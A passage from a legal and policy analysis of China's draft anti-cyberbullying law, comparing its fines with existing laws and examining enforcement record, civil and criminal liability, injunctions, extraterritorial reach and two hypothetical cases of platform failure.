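Regulators can supply such criteria after a law has passed. Beijing's police did so for the pre-2026 Cybersecurity Law with a penalty table, *违反《中华人民共和国网络安全法》处罚裁量基准*. Under that table, a company that neglected its basic security duties without causing harm received a correction order and a warning. It faced a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if it ignored the order, offended again or caused harm such as a data leak. The accompanying rules split that range at 50,000 yuan and set separate bands for managers. A similar table for cyberbullying could base penalties on how many people were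 attacked, how long the platform took to respond and whether it had ignored an earlier order.

### How the fines compare with existing law

The draft's maximum fines match those in the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, for a company that fails to stop information that is illegal to publish. A platform that leaves up unlawful abuse therefore risks about the same fine today as it would under the draft. The draft mainly adds duties that a platform can breach, such as those on the early-warning model and the evidence tool.

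| Law | Lower bands for companies | Top band for companies | Maximum for responsible staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft anti-cyberbullying law | Up to 2 million yuan | 2 million to 10 million yuan | 1 million yuan |
| Cybersecurity Law, failure to act on prohibited information | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan; 500,000 to 2 million yuan if the company refuses to correct the failure or the case is serious | 2 million to 10 million yuan | 1 million yuan |
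| Personal Information Protection Law | Up to 1 million yuan if the company refuses to correct the breach | Up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover | 1 million yuan, and a possible ban from senior posts |

The Administrative Penalty Law forbids authorities to fine the same unlawful act twice. If an act violated both the draft and the Cybersecurity Law, a regulator would have to use the law with the higher fine and could not add the two maximum fines together. But a platform that failed to remove abuse and later refused to help inspectors would have committed two acts and could receive two fines.

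In September 2022 the CAC proposed a maximum fine in the Cybersecurity Law of 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of turnover, following the model of the Personal Information Protection Law, as Duan, Cai and Jin of the law firm Han Kun explain in *简评《关于修改〈中华人民共和国网络安全法〉的决定（征求意见稿）》*. A new draft followed in March 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*. The version that the legislature adopted that October set a much lower maximum of 10 million yuan, but still allowed closure or loss of licence for serious offences, which China Daily had noted in the bill.

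In An's article, Yin proposes tying fines under the anti-cyberbullying law to a platform's revenue. The idea is sound, since a fixed maximum weighs least on the companies with the most users. But the legislature chose a fixed amount for a closely related law only a year ago, so it would need a reason to treat cyberbullying differently.

As the penalties now stand, a large platform could also be fined more for leaking evidence of abuse than for leaving the abuse online. If it left the face-swapped video of the student up for a week, the fine could not exceed 10 million yuan. If it removed the video promptly but then leaked the evidence file with the student's personal data, it could be fined 5 per cent of its turnover. A company that looked only at the maximum fines would spend more on protecting the file than on stopping the abuse.

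### What regulators have done so far

Regulators have often used much milder measures than the law allows. On 11 September 2025 the CAC announced action against Xiaohongshu, a social media platform, over celebrity gossip and other trivial material high on its list of trending topics. Within two weeks it had announced similar action against Weibo, Kuaishou, Toutiao and UC over their lists. The measures were a summons, an order to correct the problem by a deadline, a warning and strict treatment of the employees responsible. The CAC did not mention a fine in any of these announcements.

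This shows that a well-known company can break content rules and still receive only the lightest penalties. Those penalties are not trivial, though, since a public reprimand from the CAC can worry investors and lead to managers losing their jobs.

Regulators have also used repeated small fines. In December 2021 the CAC announced a 3 million yuan fine for Weibo over unlawful content. Weibo had already received 44 penalties that year, with fines totalling 14.3 million yuan, an average of about 325,000 yuan each. Weibo could evidently treat fines of that size as a running cost. The draft would let a regulator impose much more for a single failure, but the regulator would have to be willing to exceed the amounts it has used in the past.

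The record on missing AI labels is less clear. The totals from the 2026 campaigns show how platforms treated their users, but not whether the CAC fined any platform for failing to check metadata or offer a way to declare AI content. Other companies could see how much effort the CAC expects if it published the platform's name, the duty breached and the sanction in each case.

### Fine, closure or personal liability

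The maximum fine of 10 million yuan would be a much heavier burden for a small platform than for a large one. Tencent, which owns WeChat, had revenue of about 660 billion yuan in 2024. The fine would have been 0.0015 per cent of that, or about eight minutes' revenue. Zhihu, a much smaller question-and-answer platform, had revenue of about 3.6 billion yuan that year, so the fine would have been 0.28 per cent, or about one day's revenue. For a hobby forum that earns 500,000 yuan a year, it would equal 20 years' revenue.

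A ceiling of 5 per cent of turnover would allow fines of up to about 33 billion yuan for Tencent and 180 million yuan for Zhihu. The CAC came close to that share in July 2022, when it fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan for data offences, over 4 per cent of its 2021 revenue. It also fined two Didi executives 1 million yuan each.

For a company of Zhihu's size, the fine alone may be too small to justify good protection. Suppose a team that responds to attacks day and night costs 5 million yuan a year. Without the team, the company expects one serious failure a year, with a one-in-ten chance of the maximum fine. The expected fine is 1 million yuan, so the company saves money by not having the team. If the penalty were a week's suspension, the company would lose about 69 million yuan in revenue. At the same odds, the expected loss is 6.9 million yuan, which is more than the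 team costs.

Closure is a credible threat to some services. In April 2018 the broadcasting regulator ordered ByteDance to permanently shut Neihan Duanzi, a popular app for sharing jokes. But the government is very unlikely to close WeChat over one attack on a student, because hundreds of millions of people use it to pay, work and talk to their families. For a very large platform, suspending part of the service is a more believable threat. In June 2020 Beijing's internet regulator made Weibo suspend its list of trending topics, which attracts both readers and advertisers, for a week.

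A personal fine would get a manager's attention when a company fine might not. For someone who earns 500,000 yuan a year, 1 million yuan is two years' pay. But it would be hard to decide who was "directly responsible". If the head of moderation asked for night staff and the finance director refused, the regulator may still find it easier to fine the head of moderation, whose name is on the decisions. The risk of a fine would also give heads of moderation a strong personal reason to delete anything doubtful. The law should direct personal fines at those who controlled the budget or knowingly ignored a problem.

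A short suspension of the feature that spread the abuse, such as recommendations or trending topics, looks like the best deterrent for large platforms because it costs them more than the fine and doesn't affect people's private messages. For small platforms, the fine is already severe, and a regulator would need to keep it well below the maximum to avoid accidentally closing them.

### Civil liability

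A victim can also sue. Kenneth Zhou reports that Article 54 would make a platform jointly liable if it failed to act when it knew or should have known that a user was cyberbullying through its service. Article 1197 of the Civil Code already has a similar rule for any infringement online, so Article 54 would mainly confirm that the existing rule covers cyberbullying.

Joint and several liability lets the victim collect the whole sum from either party. If a court awards the student 60,000 yuan and the person who uploaded the video can pay only 5,000, the platform must pay the other 55,000 and can then try to recover it from the uploader. The student also doesn't have to find and sue hundreds of people, most of whom wrote a few comments.

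Under a separate rule in Article 1195 of the Civil Code, a platform that receives a valid notice and does too little shares liability only for the additional harm its inaction causes. A platform that receives a notice two hours into an attack would be liable under this rule for the harm its inaction caused after that. To hold it liable for the first two hours as well, the student would have to show that the platform knew or should have known about the attack earlier.

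Courts already have criteria for "should have known". The Supreme People's Court's rules on online infringement of personal rights direct judges to consider, among other things:

- whether the platform recommended, ranked or edited the material, by hand or automatically;
- how obvious the infringement was and how many people viewed it within a given time;
- what prevention was technically possible, and whether the platform took reasonable steps;
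- how the platform dealt with repeated infringements by the same user.

The draft could make this test stricter in practice. Once every platform has to run an early-warning model, a court can reasonably ask what a working model would have detected. A platform that never built one could not use the lack of alerts as a defense. If a platform did build one, an unopened alert in its logs would be strong evidence that it knew about the abuse.

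Damages are unlikely to worry a big company. Xinhua reports that a person who suffers serious mental harm could claim compensation, but the Civil Code already allows this, and Chinese courts usually award modest sums. Having to explain its decisions in court may be a greater burden for the platform.

#### Injunctions

Article 37 of the draft covers abuse that is continuing or about to begin. A victim can apply to a local court where either side lives, the respondent does business or the infringement took place. If the victim is a child, or is too frightened to apply, a relative, school, women's federation or residents' committee can apply instead. The court "must accept" (应当受理) the application. An counts this requirement among the draft's main strengths.

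A court that accepts an application agrees only to consider it. Article 997 of the Civil Code already lets courts issue such orders, but Zhu Wei told Xinmin Weekly in 2023 that the problem was that courts would not use it, not a shortage of applicants. Article 37 does not require judges to grant more orders, and it sets no deadline for their decisions. China's Anti-Domestic Violence Law gives courts 72 hours to decide on a protection order, or 24 hours in urgent cases. The same limits would make sense in Article 37.

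Article 37 is narrower than the existing rule, Article 997, in one way. Article 997 requires evidence of a current or imminent infringement and a danger of harm that is hard to repair. Article 37 also requires that the platform has failed to take the necessary measures. If courts treated Article 37 as replacing Article 997 for online abuse, a victim would have to complain to the platform and wait before going to court. The legislature should make clear that victims can still use Article 997.

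Article 37 also does not expressly allow the court to give orders to the platform. It refers to the people carrying out the abuse and requires the police and other departments to help enforce the order, without mentioning platforms. During an attack, an order against 600 account holders would be almost useless to the student, whereas an order requiring the platform to remove the video and any copies could work within minutes.

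### When a failure becomes a crime

The crime of refusing to perform network security management duties has been in Article 286-1 of the Criminal Law since 2015. A service provider commits it only if all of the following are true:

1. It has failed to perform a security duty that a law or administrative regulation places on it.
2. A regulator has ordered it to correct the failure.
3. It has refused to do so.
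4. The result is serious, for example because unlawful information has spread widely or evidence of a crime has been lost.

The maximum sentence is three years in prison. A court can fine the company and punish the managers and staff directly responsible.

Under a 2019 judicial interpretation, a regulator's order must be in writing. Unlawful information has spread widely if, for instance, there are 200 unlawful videos or 2,000 other unlawful items, or if people have clicked on the material 50,000 times. The 4,000 comments about the student could pass the 2,000-item threshold within hours if a court found at least half of them unlawful. Even then, the platform would have committed no crime if no regulator had yet ordered it to act.

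In 2023 the authorities proposed applying this crime to platforms that left cyberbullying online to attract attention or traffic, according to Xinmin Weekly. The final guidance, issued that September, dropped the motive requirement. A platform that ignores an order through disorganisation can therefore also be guilty if its conduct amounts to a refusal.

Prosecutors have rarely used the offence because a company that receives a written order from the CAC can avoid prosecution by obeying it. The threat of prosecution is therefore useful once regulators are involved, but it gives a platform little reason to act quickly during the first six hours.

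### Abusers and platforms abroad

Zhu Wei told Du that the second paragraph of Article 3 could subject abusers abroad to legal proceedings and penalties under Chinese law. Kenneth Zhou warns that foreign platforms serving Chinese users can no longer assume that staying offshore protects them.

The text supports that warning only in part. Hosting a post is not obviously the same as carrying out cyberbullying, and Chinese lawmakers have used more explicit wording elsewhere to reach companies that assist or serve users. Article 3 of the Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law (2022) uses nearly the same sentence as Article 3 of the draft, but adds those abroad who provide products or services that help the fraud. The separate cybercrime bill of January 2026 expressly covers foreign organisations that serve users in China. The draft's Article 3 contains neither provision. Zhou's reading could still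 rest on that article's first paragraph, which applies the law to cyberbullying within China, since two people in Shanghai might well use a foreign platform.

What the authorities could enforce depends on what the target has in China:

| Target | What could realistically happen |
|---|---|
| Foreign company with a Chinese subsidiary | Fines and orders against the subsidiary, or removal of its app from Chinese app stores |
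| Foreign platform with no presence in China | Blocking, which has no effect on services such as X and YouTube that China already blocks |
| Abuser abroad who uses a Chinese platform | Removal of the posts and closure of the account |
| Abuser abroad with property or family in China, or who travels there | Fines, civil claims or prosecution, with property in China available to pay |

Foreign courts generally do not collect another state's fines. A victim who won damages in China could ask a court abroad to enforce the judgment, but a 2010 US federal law bars American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that do not meet US standards of free speech. China's Cybersecurity Law allows the authorities to freeze the assets of people abroad who endanger the country's network security, though using that power against people who post insults would stretch its purpose.

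The provision may therefore matter most to Chinese people living overseas, who may have much more to lose than a foreign company with no office in China. Someone in Toronto who posts about a corrupt mayor at home, for example, may have an elderly parent in the mayor's city and own a flat there. Human Rights Watch calls the overseas reach of the cybercrime bill abusive, and this provision raises a similar concern.

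### The platform that missed the attack

Suppose the platform in the student's case has built everything that Article 13 requires and has reviewers on duty. The attackers use new coded language that the platform's classifier does not recognise, and nobody complains. After four hours, some of them switch to ordinary insults and the software opens a case. A reviewer removes the video and the comments within 15 minutes, but by then the student has received more than 2,700 comments.

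The platform has probably not breached the removal duty, which begins when it finds the abuse. It has not clearly breached the monitoring duty either, since Article 13 requires only a working system. If a regulator still wanted to punish it, the platform could defend itself under the Administrative Penalty Law, which normally spares a party that can prove it was not at fault. The platform would need test results, staffing records and a log of the case as proof. It would be reasonable to order the platform to add the new code to its feature library, but not to fine it.

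The civil claim is less certain. If the platform's algorithm recommended the video to most of its viewers, a court might decide that someone should have reviewed it sooner. Li Bencan argues that platforms should be liable for failing to act only so far as action was necessary, possible and reasonable to expect. Action was clearly necessary here. Whether it was possible depends on how new the code was. If the code had appeared in three other attacks the week before, the platform could have caught it, and the student would have a much better case.

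### The platform that ignored complaints

Now suppose the software works no better, but a friend complains ten minutes after the upload and the student sends a valid notice 30 minutes after it. Nobody reads either message until the next morning. If the comments arrive at a steady rate, about 3,670 of the 4,000 come after the student's notice.

This platform has breached the duties to handle complaints and notices promptly. A regulator should reject any argument the platform might make that it never "found" the abuse because no employee had opened the messages, since accepting it would reward companies for leaving messages unread. A fine within the band up to 2 million yuan seems appropriate, and it should be towards the top if the platform had no night staff or had ignored complaints before. The student could claim for the additional harm after the notice, which is nearly all the harm in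 this case.

The platform has still committed no crime. That could change if the CAC ordered it in writing to remove the remaining copies and the platform left them up while views passed 50,000.

The top band of fines depends on consequences, so it fits these two cases badly. If the first student died and the second recovered, the careful platform would have the more serious outcome. The defence of no fault would protect that platform only if it could prove its case, perhaps amid public anger over the death. The legislature could avoid this by reserving fines above 2 million yuan for platforms that both caused very serious harm and ignored a notice, alert or order that should have led them to prevent it.
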